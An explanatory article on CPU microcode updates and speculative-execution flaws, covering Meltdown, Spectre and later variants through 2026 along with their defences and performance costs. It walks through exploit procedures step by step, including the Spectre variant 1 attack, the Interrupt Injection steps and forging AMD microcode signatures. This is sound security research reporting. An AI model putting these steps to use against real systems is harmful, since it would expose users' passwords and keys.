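A switch that firmware controls works only if the firmware's author cooperates. Intel used the BIOS to block AVX-512, a set of instructions for processing large amounts of data at once, on its 12th-generation chips. It did this as a product decision, not to fix a flaw. The motherboard maker MSI then released a BIOS that bypassed the block. PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good* reports that Intel responded by fusing the feature off in new chips, which disables it permanently at the factory. People who already had an early chip could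 keep using AVX-512 as long as they did not update their BIOS. Fusing off a faulty feature would likewise protect only people who bought new chips, and existing owners would still need an update.

The best-known feature that Intel has switched off because of a flaw is TSX, which it introduced in 2013. TSX lets a program make several changes to memory as a single transaction, so that other threads see either all of the changes or none. Without it, a program usually protects shared data with a lock, which makes other threads wait. In 2014 Intel found that TSX could cause unpredictable behaviour on the first processors to include it. The company issued a microcode update that turned the feature off, and offered working TSX only on later chips.

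The update fixed the bug by disabling TSX. Programs kept working because Intel had always required them to check whether the processor supported TSX and to have a fallback in case a transaction failed. They lost only the speed TSX had given them, and how much that mattered depended on the program. In the LWN discussion, one reader said TSX brought really nice improvements and linked to a games-console emulator that used it, while another doubted that it offered much benefit in practice.

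Disabling part of a circuit's function can also slow down programs that don't use any special feature. Intel's JCC erratum of 2019 involved jump instructions that cross a 32-byte boundary in memory. The microcode fix stops the processor from storing the decoded form of these jumps for reuse, so it has to decode them each time. Developers could recover some of the speed by rebuilding their programs with padding that moved the jumps off the boundaries. But a reader at LWN objected that padded programs would take up more of the processor's cache, and that if Linux distributions adopted the padding, this would affect everyone, including owners of chips without the flaw.

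### When the update is the problem

In January 2018 a microcode update from Intel made some computers restart unexpectedly. The update gave operating systems new controls over branch prediction, the processor's guesses about which instructions come next, as a defence against one form of Spectre. Customers reported the restarts within days of Spectre's public disclosure. Intel confirmed them on 11 January for two generations of processors and later found them on others. On 22 January it asked computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the update. Microsoft then issued an emergency Windows update that turned the new defence off, and Intel began releasing corrected microcode in February.

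For those weeks, customers had to choose between a known security flaw and a computer that might restart without warning. They could remove the bad update completely by going back to an older BIOS, because a processor loses its microcode updates when the power goes off. Loading an update can also go wrong. Erratum ADL075, which Intel has since fixed, could make a 12th-generation processor hang during a microcode update.

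In 2025, researchers at Google demonstrated a more serious weakness in AMD processors, which let outsiders write their own microcode updates. The flaw, which they called EntrySign, affected chips AMD had sold since 2017, even though AMD had signed its updates throughout that time.

The mistake was in how the processor checked the signature. Signing a whole file would be slow, so the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs that. This is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. AMD computed the hash with CMAC, which is meant for two parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct files that produce a chosen result. AMD used the same key across several generations of chips, and the Google team recognised it as an example key from a NIST standard. The team could therefore make its own signing key that the processor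 would accept as AMD's. To demonstrate this, they wrote an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

An attacker needs full control of the operating system to load such an update, and the update is lost when the power goes off. Someone with that much control of a home computer has little need for the flaw. The danger is greater in data centres, where AMD sells a feature meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that runs the server. AMD used another microcode update to replace the faulty check, and the BIOS has to load it at start-up, before an attacker can load a malicious one.

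### What makes microcode updates dependable

Despite these failures, operators install microcode updates on very large numbers of machines, and withdrawals like the one in 2018 are rare. One reason is that the maker has a written specification to test against. The manual for an Intel processor defines what each instruction does to each register, and outside standards define much of the rest. A tester can compare the patched chip with those documents, and any difference counts as an error, even if it bothers no one. For example, the USB standard requires 16 pulses, so a missing pulse is an error even though nobody would have noticed it by using the port.

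Specifications also define what programmers may rely on. Intel could turn TSX off without breaking correctly written programs because Intel's rules already required those programs to work without it. The Hyper-Threading erratum is harder to deal with, partly because the manual specifies so little about timing, so neither customers nor testers have a figure to compare the delay with.

The other reason is that most corrections are small and their location is known. An update that intercepts a few microcode addresses changes only the instructions that use them, so Intel's engineers can concentrate their tests on those instructions and the ones that interact with them. This leaves much less to test than a new chip would, although the update may still fail, since the errors that reached customers often involved unusual combinations of events. The January 2018 update was a larger change than most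 because it added controls over branch prediction, which affects nearly every program. Intel also had to deliver it around the time of a public disclosure. Intel did not publish a detailed explanation of the restarts, so it is unclear how much the size of the change or the timing contributed to them.

Unlike processor vendors, developers who retrain a language model to remove a flaw have no document that defines the correct answer to every prompt, and the change they make is spread over a great many weights.

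## Meltdown and Spectre: how they work and what the fixes cost

A processor can meet its written specification and still leak secrets. Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018 after months of secrecy, let a program read memory it should not see, but not change it. The vulnerable chips gave the right result for every instruction, but their manuals put no limit on the other traces an instruction could leave. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) therefore call these flaws design faults rather than bugs.

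### Caches and speculative execution

Processors are much faster than main memory. Fetching one value from memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so the chip keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories of its own. A value in the fastest cache arrives in about three cycles. A program cannot look inside the cache directly, but it can tell whether a value was there by timing how long the value takes to read.

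Slow memory causes the most trouble at a branch, where the program's next step depends on a value that has not arrived yet. With speculative execution, the chip runs ahead instead of waiting. It guesses which way the program will go, based on what happened at that branch before, and first saves its registers, the handful of values it is working on. If the guess was wrong, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, tested a laptop whose processor ran nearly 200 instructions ahead.

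The chip restores its registers but not its cache, so anything it fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache. Designers had considered this harmless because the program still produced the right answer.

### Spectre variant 1

The original Spectre paper illustrates the first variant with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The lines belong to the victim, which could be the operating system's kernel, and the number x comes from an outsider. The first line is a bounds check, which ensures that x points to an item in the list array1. Without it, a large enough x could point past the end of the list to any other byte in the victim's memory. The second line reads item x and uses its value to pick a position in another list, array2.

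An attacker who wants a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of x, so that the chip learns to expect the check to pass. The paper's demonstration program makes five valid calls for each malicious one.
2. The attacker pushes array1_size and array2 out of the cache, for example by reading a lot of unrelated data. The chip will now have to wait for array1_size.
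3. The attacker calls the code again, with x set to the distance between the start of array1 and the secret byte. While the chip waits for array1_size, it guesses that the check will pass and reads the secret. Suppose the secret is 84, the code for a capital T. The chip multiplies it by 256 and fetches position 21,504 of array2, which puts that part of the list in the cache.
4. The value of array1_size arrives. The chip finds that x was too large and restores its registers, but position 21,504 is still in the cache.
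5. The attacker times a read of array2 at each of the positions 0, 256, 512 and so on up to 65,280. Only the read at 21,504 is fast. Dividing by 256 gives 84.

Multiplying by 256 spaces out the addresses in array2 that correspond to different values. Caches fetch memory in blocks of typically 64 or 128 bytes, so without the spacing many values would share a block and the attacker could not tell them apart. An attacker who has no access to array2 can instead call the victim's code again with a valid x and time the call.

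By repeating these steps, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second with unoptimised code. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Chrome had already made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so they built their own clock from a second thread that counted continuously.

### Variant 2 and Meltdown

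Variant 1 requires the victim's code to contain a bounds check like the one above. Variant 2 uses indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up while running. The chip predicts these destinations from a table of earlier jumps. To save space, the table records only part of each address, and on the Intel chips in the Spectre study, two threads on the same core could influence each other's predictions. An attacker's program can therefore make jumps that cause the chip to predict a false destination for a jump in the victim's program.

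The false destination has to be code already in the victim's memory. The attacker searches that code for a gadget, a short run of instructions that happens to read memory and leave a trace in the cache. Running the gadget speculatively doesn't change the program's results. In their Windows demonstration, Kocher and colleagues found a gadget in a shared system library and used it to read the memory of another program, whose programmer had made no mistake.

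Meltdown does not need the victim's code. Until 2018, the major operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space to make switching between the program and the kernel quick. A permission bit stopped the program from reading the kernel's memory. The kernel's part of the address space usually included most or all of the computer's physical memory, and so the data of every other program.

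When a program reads a forbidden address, the processor raises an exception, which normally ends the program. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues found in *Meltdown* (2018) that on Intel chips, the next few instructions could use the forbidden data before the exception took effect. Those instructions use the forbidden byte to choose one of 256 places in a list, and the attacker then times reads of the list, as in Spectre. The attacker can survive the exception by doing the forbidden read in a second process and letting that process crash. Putting the read inside a TSX transaction is faster, because a failed transaction raises no exception. TSX raised the attack's speed from 123 to 503 kilobytes a second, enough to copy 8 gigabytes of memory in under five hours. The researchers recovered passwords saved in Firefox.

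### Why later chips lost Meltdown and kept Spectre

Meltdown breaks a rule that the chip already has. The permission bit marks the address as off limits to the program, but the vulnerable chips acted on it too late. A designer can fix this by making sure that forbidden data never reaches another instruction. Lipp and colleagues suggested reserving the upper half of all addresses for the kernel, so that the chip could recognise a forbidden address immediately, and expected this to slow the chip very little. They could not reproduce the attack on AMD's processors. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) reports that some IBM and Arm chips were vulnerable as well as Intel's, but that processors designed after the discovery are not.

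In Spectre, the victim reads memory it is allowed to read, so making the chip check permissions earlier would not help. The only error is a wrong guess, and no processor can guess correctly every time. Designers could try to hide the traces, but the cache is only one of many places where a trace can remain. For instance, a speculative multiplication keeps the multiplying circuit busy, which delays the next multiplication by an amount that may depend on the secret. Kocher and colleagues concluded that defences limited to the cache would probably not be enough.

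The remaining option is to end speculation altogether. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, a 2023 survey of Spectre defences, calls this the only approach so far that removes every variant. How much it would slow a chip is disputed. Mcilroy and colleagues changed the code that Chrome generates from JavaScript, adding an instruction at every branch to hold back speculation, and a standard test ran 2.8 times slower. But that instruction was designed to hold back memory reads, so the result is only a rough guide to how a chip without speculation would perform. According to the survey, most papers dismiss the idea without measuring the slowdown, and the few that measured it found it similar to that of other Spectre defences.

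### Defences in four layers

For chips already sold, the first defences went into the layers above the circuits.

| Defence | Works against | Layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) | Meltdown | Operating system | Takes almost all kernel memory out of each program's address space |
| Fences | Variant 1 | Compiler or source code | Make the chip wait at a risky branch |
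| Index masking | Variant 1 | Compiler or source code | Changes an out-of-range x to a harmless value, even during speculation |
| Retpolines | Variant 2 | Compiler | Replace indirect branches with a sequence the attacker cannot steer |
| Predictor barriers | Variant 2 | Microcode and operating system | Clear or restrict what the chip has learned about branches |
| Coarser timers | Attacks from web pages | Browser | Make cache timing slower and harder |
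| Site isolation | Attacks from web pages | Browser | Gives each website its own process |

KPTI began as KAISER, a patch designed to hide the location of the kernel's data from other attacks. It turned out to stop Meltdown too. A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical memory. With KPTI, the operating system keeps two page tables for each program, a full one for use inside the kernel and one with almost no kernel memory for use while the program runs. Meltdown can't read kernel memory that the second table doesn't map. A few small areas stay mapped because the processor needs them to enter the kernel.

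A retpoline relies on chips predicting returns separately from other indirect jumps. When a program calls a subroutine, the chip records where the call came from and predicts a return to that point. The retpoline makes a call, then overwrites the return address with the real destination. The chip's prediction leads to a small loop that does nothing, and the chip stays there until it reads the real address, so it never jumps to the attacker's false destination.

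Predictor barriers need two layers to cooperate. The processor had no suitable controls at first, so Intel added three by microcode update, according to *SafeSpec* (2018), a proposal for a processor that would not leak through speculation. The operating system then has to use them, for instance by clearing the predictions when it switches from one program to another. (Intel's first version of this microcode was the one it had to withdraw.)

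Several of these defences could slow a customer's machine at the same time. Gregg (2018), an engineer who tested the patches before his company put them into production, listed four possible sources of slowdown: the kernel's page-table change, the microcode, the retpolines and, for cloud customers, changes to the provider's own software.

### What the defences cost

Early reports of how much the Meltdown patch slowed computers varied widely. *SafeSpec* cites a slowdown of up to 800 per cent for programs that constantly call the kernel on older chips. By the end of 2018, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* described the slowdown as almost negligible on chips with a feature called PCID. Later studies that measured individual defences help explain the difference.

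Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, timed basic services of the Linux kernel, such as reading a file or receiving a message. They ran the same tests on one Intel server with Linux versions spanning about seven years, repeated each measurement 10,000 times, and traced the slowdowns to particular changes. Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022), in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, ran a version of these tests, called LEBench, on eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. They switched the defences off one after another to measure how much each one slowed the system. They also ran a JavaScript test in Firefox and several programs that mostly do calculations.

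| Defence | Work | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPTI | Average of the kernel tests | 22% | Ren and colleagues |
| KPTI | Receiving a message | 63% | Ren and colleagues |
| Retpolines | Checking which network connections are ready | 89% | Ren and colleagues |
| All Linux defaults, older Intel chips | Kernel tests | Over 30% | Behrens |
| All Linux defaults, latest chips | Kernel tests | Under 3% | Behrens |
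| Linux and Firefox defaults | JavaScript | 15–25% | Behrens |
| All Linux defaults | Heavy calculation | Usually within 0.5%, never above 2% | Behrens |
| Index masking | JavaScript in Chrome's engine | 10% | Mcilroy and colleagues |

Most of these defences do extra work whenever the processor crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel. KPTI switches page tables when entering the kernel and again when leaving it. Ren and colleagues found that this raised the fixed overhead of a round trip from under 100 cycles to between 400 and 500, which adds about 0.15 microseconds on their 2.4-gigahertz server. A program that made a million round trips a second would take about 15 per cent longer to do the same work, while one that made ten thousand would take 0.15 per cent longer. A program that calculates for minutes without calling the kernel hardly slows down.

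The slowdown also depends on the chip's age. On older processors, each switch of page tables emptied the TLB, which stores recently used addresses, so the chip had to look them up again. PCID lets the chip label each entry as belonging to the program or the kernel, so it can keep both. For the shortest file read in Ren and colleagues' tests, the feature cut the slowdown from 113 to 47 per cent. That is still large, but few programs spend all their time on tiny reads. Ren and colleagues found that a Spark data-processing job spent 3 per cent of its time in the kernel, while the database Redis spent 41 per cent. If everything in the kernel took 22 per cent longer, the Spark job would slow down by less than 1 per cent and Redis by about 9 per cent.

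Better programming reduced some of the other slowdowns. A retpoline adds 30 to 35 cycles to each indirect branch, and one kernel service for checking network connections used 31 of these branches, so it ran 68 per cent slower. Nearly all of them came from three places in the code and usually led to one of a few destinations. Ren and colleagues added a test for the common destinations, followed by an ordinary jump, which variant 2 cannot exploit. This cut the slowdown to 5.7 per cent with no loss of security.

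The largest improvement in Behrens's results came from new hardware. On the latest chips, Linux no longer needs KPTI, and the slowdown on the kernel tests fell by a factor of ten. The JavaScript slowdown barely changed, because the browser's defences are mostly against variant 1, to which new chips are still vulnerable. A browser also can't limit its protection to boundary crossings. Firefox adds a mask to every array access in a page's code, so the chip can't begin fetching an item until it knows the length of the array. Each delay is tiny, but the JavaScript test makes many millions of these accesses.

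These figures are for the defences that people normally use, which do not stop every variant. The 2023 survey argues that Behrens and colleagues claim to measure the slowdown from mitigating Spectre but cover too few defences to do so. Complete protection would presumably slow computers more. Still, these figures are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to leave the default settings on.

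### Declining the cost

Some users and developers have decided that a particular defence is not worth the slowdown. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, chose to leave Spectre defences out of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use Intel graphics chips for general calculation. The change improved performance by up to 20 per cent, according to a Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*, but only programs that calculate on the graphics chip benefit.

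Canonical and Intel agreed on the change because the Linux kernel already had its own Spectre defences, which stay on, and they judged that the extra ones in the graphics software added too little security to justify the lost speed. Intel already left the extra defences out of the ready-made copies it offered for download. People who run a modified kernel without the usual patches would lose more protection, and the software's build process warns them about this. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with the decision because Spectre attacks are difficult to carry out and rarely yield useful data, and attackers have much easier ways into a computer.

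Linux's developers had made a similar choice earlier. Firefox used to run with a defence against a later Spectre variant that slowed it down, because Linux turned the defence on for any program that used a certain security feature. From January 2022, new versions of Linux left the defence off unless a program turned it on, which Firefox did not do.

Whether such a choice is reasonable depends on whose code the computer runs. Spectre and Meltdown mainly threaten machines where an attacker can already run a program, which includes any computer that opens web pages and any cloud server with more than one customer. A research group that runs only its own software on its own server faces much less risk. Linux lets a computer's owner turn off most of the defences, and the owner usually knows better than the chip maker who else is using the machine.

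### Whether software can close the class

Kocher and colleagues described the first software and microcode defences as stop-gaps. Mcilroy and colleagues at Google spent the next year trying to protect Chrome, then argued that software alone could not provide full protection on existing chips. Chrome runs code from untrusted websites. It had relied partly on JavaScript's rules to stop that code from reading other data in the same process, but speculative execution is not bound by those rules.

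Part of their argument is that an attacker can tell a fast read from a slow one even with a less precise clock, which browser makers had hoped would hide the difference. That difference can be as small as 3 nanoseconds, while a typical clock available to a program ticks once every 1,000. But an attacker can repeat the same operation in a loop, and after about 330 repetitions the differences add up to a full tick. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that this works for nearly any optimisation, since one that could not be repeated would save only a fixed amount of time and be of little use in a long program. A chip could hide the time it saved by waiting, but that would cancel the saving. With a coarse clock, their JavaScript attack still read more than 10 bytes a second, fast enough to read most passwords within a few seconds.

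The researchers also designed a defence in the code itself, a mask that covers every kind of check in a program, not only array bounds. They proved that it stops variant 1 in a simplified model of a processor, but it slowed JavaScript by 19 per cent. It does not stop variant 2, in which the chip can jump to a place that has no mask. For another variant, which exploits the order of memory reads and writes, they found no workable software defence. Chrome also contains millions of lines of C++ that would need the same treatment. Finished defences could also be undone by mistake, as when an engineer improving the part of Chrome that generates code for JavaScript accidentally removed some of the Spectre protections.

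The argument about clocks, if correct, applies to any processor that takes shortcuts. The argument about code is weaker, because it shows only that a capable team with a strong incentive found no complete defence. A better compiler might cover more variants with less slowdown.

Google stopped trying to prevent the leak within a process and instead used site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes. A malicious page may still be able to read everything in its own process, but your bank's page is now in a different one. This protects against undiscovered variants too, provided that they cannot read across processes, and it doesn't require finding every risky branch in the browser first.

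Variant 2 and Meltdown can read data across process boundaries, so site isolation works only if KPTI and the predictor barriers, or a newer chip, protect those boundaries. Mcilroy and colleagues studied only attacks within a single process. Isolation is also hard to apply to the kernel, which serves every program on the machine and can access all their data. Linux developers therefore still have to find the risky branches and array reads in the kernel and add the fences and masks by hand.

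## Spectre variants from 2018 to 2026

The first defences against Meltdown and Spectre stopped the attacks that researchers had already published. In November 2018 Claudio Canella and colleagues looked for new ones in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*. They sorted the known attacks by cause, tried to fill the gaps in the resulting table, and found six new attacks. Researchers have kept finding more, most recently in September 2026, usually because a defence relied on a false assumption about the chip. So the early Spectre defences fixed individual instances but left the flaw class open. Defences against Meltdown have worked better, and chip makers dispute how much the remaining attacks matter.

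### A classification with gaps

Canella and colleagues separated Spectre attacks, which start from a wrong guess by the processor, from Meltdown attacks, which start from an instruction that raises an error. Most Spectre attacks abuse one of three predictors, which guess whether the program will take a branch, where an indirect jump will lead, or where a subroutine will return. An attacker can train each predictor in the victim's process or in a separate one, using a branch at the same address as the victim's or at another address that the predictor confuses with it. These four ways to train three predictors make twelve combinations. Published attacks on Intel chips had used eight of them, and the other four also worked when Canella and colleagues tried them. Some programs protected by Intel's SGX feature will run only once, which seemed to leave an attacker no chance to train the predictor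 on them. One of the new methods lets the attacker do the training outside the protected program.

The researchers tested the errors that can interrupt a program for Meltdown-type leaks. Two errors that nobody had properly investigated leaked data, and one of them enabled the first Meltdown-type attack on AMD processors. Division by zero, misaligned reads and several other errors leaked nothing.

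Meltdown's first defence was also narrow. KPTI leaves the kernel's memory out of the page table that a program uses, but Foreshadow, another attack from 2018, worked even so. Each entry in a page table has a bit that shows whether the page is present in memory. The chip should stop if the bit is off, but vulnerable Intel chips first sent the entry's address to the fastest cache, which supplied any data it held for that address. A customer's virtual machine on a cloud server could use this to read data belonging to the server or to other customers. New chips can block Meltdown-type leaks by passing on a dummy value instead of the forbidden data.

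Spectre has no simple remedy. In April 2018, developers had protected only about 15 places in the Linux kernel against variant 1, while a tool for finding vulnerable code listed 736 candidates, many of them false alarms. By version 5.0, the developers had added about 120 masks. They had also removed the protection from 13 places, which suggested to Canella and colleagues that the developers were unsure what needed fixing.

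### Retpolines and returns

Retpolines, which turn indirect jumps into returns, are safe only if an attacker cannot steer returns. The chip predicts returns from a short list of where recent calls came from. Canella and colleagues described a weakness in this method in 2018. The list has a fixed length, so a long enough series of returns uses it up. Intel chips since the Skylake generation then fall back on the indirect-jump predictor, which retpolines were supposed to avoid.

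In *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi (2022) used this behaviour to read kernel memory on fully patched machines, and found many exploitable returns in the Linux kernel. On AMD chips the attack worked even when the list had not run out, because a planted entry in the jump predictor could misdirect a return whose address matched it.

According to the history of these defences in Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, AMD's repairs then failed too. AMD first sent every return in the kernel through one central return instruction, and cleaned the predictor's entry for that address each time a program entered the kernel. This defence assumed that only branches could trigger a branch prediction. But the chip predicts before it has decoded the instruction, so an attacker could make it behave as if there were a branch where there was none. An attack called Inception used such phantom calls to fill the list of return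 addresses with an address of the attacker's choice. AMD's next defence, saferet, makes a real call immediately before each return, so that the newest address on the list is always harmless.

### Separating programs from the kernel

Intel moved its defence against variant 2 into hardware with eIBRS, a feature of its newer chips that keeps predictions learned from ordinary programs apart from those the kernel uses. In 2022 researchers got around it with Branch History Injection. The predictor looks up an indirect jump partly by its address and partly by a running record of the branches the processor has just taken. eIBRS separated the stored destinations but not this record. A program could therefore choose its last few branches before calling the kernel so that the kernel's jump matched the entry for a different kernel jump, and the chip then ran the code at that other jump's destination.

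At first the attack seemed to require eBPF, which lets programs run small pieces of their own code inside the kernel. Linux could deny eBPF to ordinary users, but researchers later carried out the attack without it. Intel's mitigation was to clear the record on entry to the kernel or, on newer chips, to isolate it in hardware.

*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) describes an attack on the way the processor labels its branch predictions. To keep kernel predictions separate, the processor has to record whether each branch ran in a program or in the kernel. It updates the predictor in the background, slightly after the branch has run. If the processor switches to the kernel before the update finishes, a prediction learned from the program can end up with the kernel's label. The designers had assumed that the predictor would always handle updates and switches in the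 right order.

Some failures were ordinary bugs. Intel's predictor barrier, for example, is supposed to erase all indirect-branch predictions, but faulty microcode on two of Intel's core designs let some return predictions survive it (Wikner, 2024, *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*). Intel could fix the microcode without changing the idea behind the defence.

*Training Solo*, also from 2025, is a harder case for isolation because its attacks would work even if the isolation were perfect. Wiebing and Giuffrida got the kernel to train its own predictor. Linux lets ordinary programs install small filters that the kernel runs on their system calls or network traffic, and Docker and Chrome both use them. An attacker can write a filter whose branches leave the record needed to make the predictor mispredict a later jump in the kernel, so all the training happens on the kernel's side of the barrier.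 Canella and colleagues had warned in 2018 that cleaning the predictor before entering the victim might not help if the victim did the training itself.

Wiebing and Giuffrida also found that on some Intel chips a direct jump, whose destination is written into the instruction, could train the prediction for an indirect jump. Intel's barrier did not erase these predictions, so one user's program could again attack another's.

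Their attacks did not apply to AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. AMD's documentation had led most people to think that these chips isolate kernel predictions much as Intel's do. In the researchers' tests, however, the chips fetched the predicted code but did not run it, so they effectively did not speculate at indirect jumps in the kernel. This behavior blocks a whole group of attacks without anyone having to foresee them, but only inside the kernel. Later in 2025, a group at ETH Zürich attacked a Zen 4 server from a virtual machine and read memory from the ordinary program running that virtual machine (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025). The attack, VMScape, exposed disk encryption keys.

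### Interrupt Injection

AMD's saferet cleans the return prediction just before the processor uses it. Only two instructions, six bytes of code, separate the cleaning from the use. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan, at MIT, showed that an attacker can get into that gap with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a piece of kernel code called a handler. Their attack on an AMD Zen 2 machine, with Linux's default defences on, works like this:

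1. The attacker's program plants false entries in the predictor for addresses in the interrupt handler.
2. It sets a timer and asks the kernel to write some data.
3. The kernel reaches a return, and saferet puts a harmless address at the top of the list.
4. If the timer goes off in the next two instructions, the processor runs the handler. The planted entries cause phantom calls, which put the attacker's address on the list.
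5. The kernel resumes and carries out its return. The chip predicts the attacker's address and briefly runs the code there, which leaves a trace in the cache.

The attacker can lengthen the gap by pushing saferet's code out of the cache. Even so, only about 2 per cent of attempts had the timer go off at the right moment with useful values in the registers, so the researchers ran the attack on all eight cores at once. They read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92 per cent of the bytes correct. In five of ten trials they also located the file that holds the root password's hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can try to crack. A trial took 18 minutes on average.

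Trujillo and Yan used interrupts to cause wrong predictions in the kernel on Intel chips, but they did not build a complete attack. They say a complete attack would need suitable code in the kernel, which earlier studies had found.

Cleaning the predictor again when the interrupt ends should work for AMD, which plans to correct the problem with a Linux patch. On older Intel chips, it could help the attacker, because the attack relies on the interrupt leaving the same branch record every time, and clearing the record would make it more uniform. Intel confirmed the behaviour but does not consider a new defence necessary, and says its existing guidance covers this kind of attack. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not prevent the attack. Arm, which uses similar defences, told them that it does not actively protect against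 this type of leak.

### Branch Target Reuse

The attack published in September 2026 exploits predictions that outlast the code they came from. Browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel compile some code while running and later reuse its memory for other code. The processor prevents the old instructions from running by mistake, but VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that the processor may keep the old jump predictions.

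VUSec, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, installed a filter in the Linux kernel, ran it to train the predictor, then removed it and put a second filter in the same memory. The next time the kernel jumped to the filter, the chip predicted a jump to the first filter's starting point, which was now in the middle of the second filter. Instructions on these chips vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions if the chip starts reading partway through one. The researchers chose numbers in the second filter that would form memory-leaking instructions when read from that point. They recovered the root password's hash on a recent Intel machine despite all the defences enabled on it.

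The method also threatens masks, such as those Oracle's GraalVM puts before every memory access by untrusted code. A stale prediction can send the processor straight to the access, skipping the mask. In VUSec's tests, GraalVM's own activity erased the stale predictions before the researchers could use them, but they saw no fundamental reason why this would always happen. They also found the attack feasible in Firefox, though they did not complete an exploit.

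Linux now uses the barrier to erase predictions on all cores when a new filter reuses memory where an earlier one ran. Processor makers told VUSec that defenses against the attack already existed and that software developers should apply them. This is true for the kernel, but each developer of a runtime or browser first has to learn that old code can leave predictions behind.

### The same flaw in RISC-V chips

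Nearly all of this research concerned Intel, AMD and Arm processors, whose makers have watched each other's designs for decades. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), presented in August, tested processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set available to any company. It covered every commercially available RISC-V processor that runs instructions out of order, all made by SiFive or T-Head. All were vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks, and the researchers read arbitrary kernel memory on one of them. Many people had thought that the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to have the flaw.

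RISC-V lacked most of the software defences developed since 2018, in compilers and applications as well as in Linux. It has no dedicated instruction for holding back speculation, so the researchers had to find out by experiment which instructions happen to do so on current chips, and a future chip might behave differently.

This is the best evidence that Spectre comes from speculative execution itself rather than from a mistake that one company made and others copied. It also shows that the newcomers benefited little from eight years of repairs, since most of those repairs were for particular chips and programs.

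### How much the new variants matter

Chip makers reasonably object to counting variants, because a paper may present a new way to carry out an old attack, which a defence against the old attack may stop. AMD (2026) made this point in April when it classed a leak through the timing of shared circuits as a "disclosure gadget", meaning code that could reveal a secret once an attack such as Spectre variant 1 had reached it. In August AMD responded similarly to a technique that chains several short pieces of kernel or program code, writing in *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) that the technique is not a new vulnerability and that the existing guidance still works.

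Both bulletins may well be right, but they show only that a defence is available. AMD's guidance consists of techniques for software developers, who still have to find where their code needs them. The objection also applies better to these two cases than to Retbleed or Interrupt Injection, which worked on machines that already had the recommended defences.

Many of the attacks are slow, although there is no steady trend:

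| Attack | Processor | Leak rate per second | Time to read one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, 2018 | Intel | 503 kilobytes | 2 seconds |
| Spectre variant 1, 2018 | Intel | 10 kilobytes | under 2 minutes |
| Retbleed, 2022 | AMD Zen 2 | 3.9 kilobytes | 4 minutes |
| Retbleed, 2022 | Intel Coffee Lake | 219 bytes | 76 minutes |
| Training Solo, 2025 | Intel, 10th and 11th generation | 17 kilobytes | 1 minute |
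| VMScape, 2025 | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes | 9 hours |
| Interrupt Injection, 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes | 2 days |
| Branch Target Reuse, 2026 | Intel | 8 bytes | 35 hours |

At 5.47 bytes per second, copying all 16 gigabytes of memory in Trujillo and Yan's machine would take roughly a century. But the most valuable secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys, are small enough for even a slow attack to steal. Once the attacker had found a 16-byte key, reading it would take three seconds. At 92 per cent accuracy, one or two of the bytes would be wrong, so the attacker would need to read the key a few times.

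A stronger argument for calm is that nobody seems to have caught criminals using these attacks. When Branch Privilege Injection became public in May 2025, Intel said it knew of no real-world exploitation of flaws of this kind. The 2026 disclosures describe researchers' own experiments, so they give no reason to think this has changed. One experiment tested Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code from many customers, and showed that a defence Cloudflare used in production, which moves some code into separate processes, was insufficient. Cloudflare strengthened the defence and said it had found no signs of active exploitation in the previous three years, according to The Hacker News (2026).

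Cloudflare can speak only for its own service, though, and a successful attack is hard to notice because the victim's program still gives the right results and ordinary logs don't record someone reading the cache's timing. A well-funded attacker would also have good reason to keep a working exploit secret. Still, if Schneier is right that attackers have much easier ways into a computer, the lack of known cases probably reflects limited use.

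### What a fix for the whole class would look like

The defences kept failing partly because nobody had written down what they could rely on. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on a formally verified defence, attributes these failures to unclear attacker models, overly optimistic assumptions, coding mistakes, and poor trade-offs between security and speed.

A hardware-software contract would state precisely what a chip may reveal. Suppose a program *p* runs twice, with the secrets *s* and *t*. Let *C* be the list of things the contract allows the chip to reveal, and let *H* be everything an attacker can measure. The chip keeps the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets:

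*if C(p, s) = C(p, t), then H(p, s) = H(p, t)*

In other words, when the permitted information is the same in both runs, the attacker must not be able to tell the runs apart.

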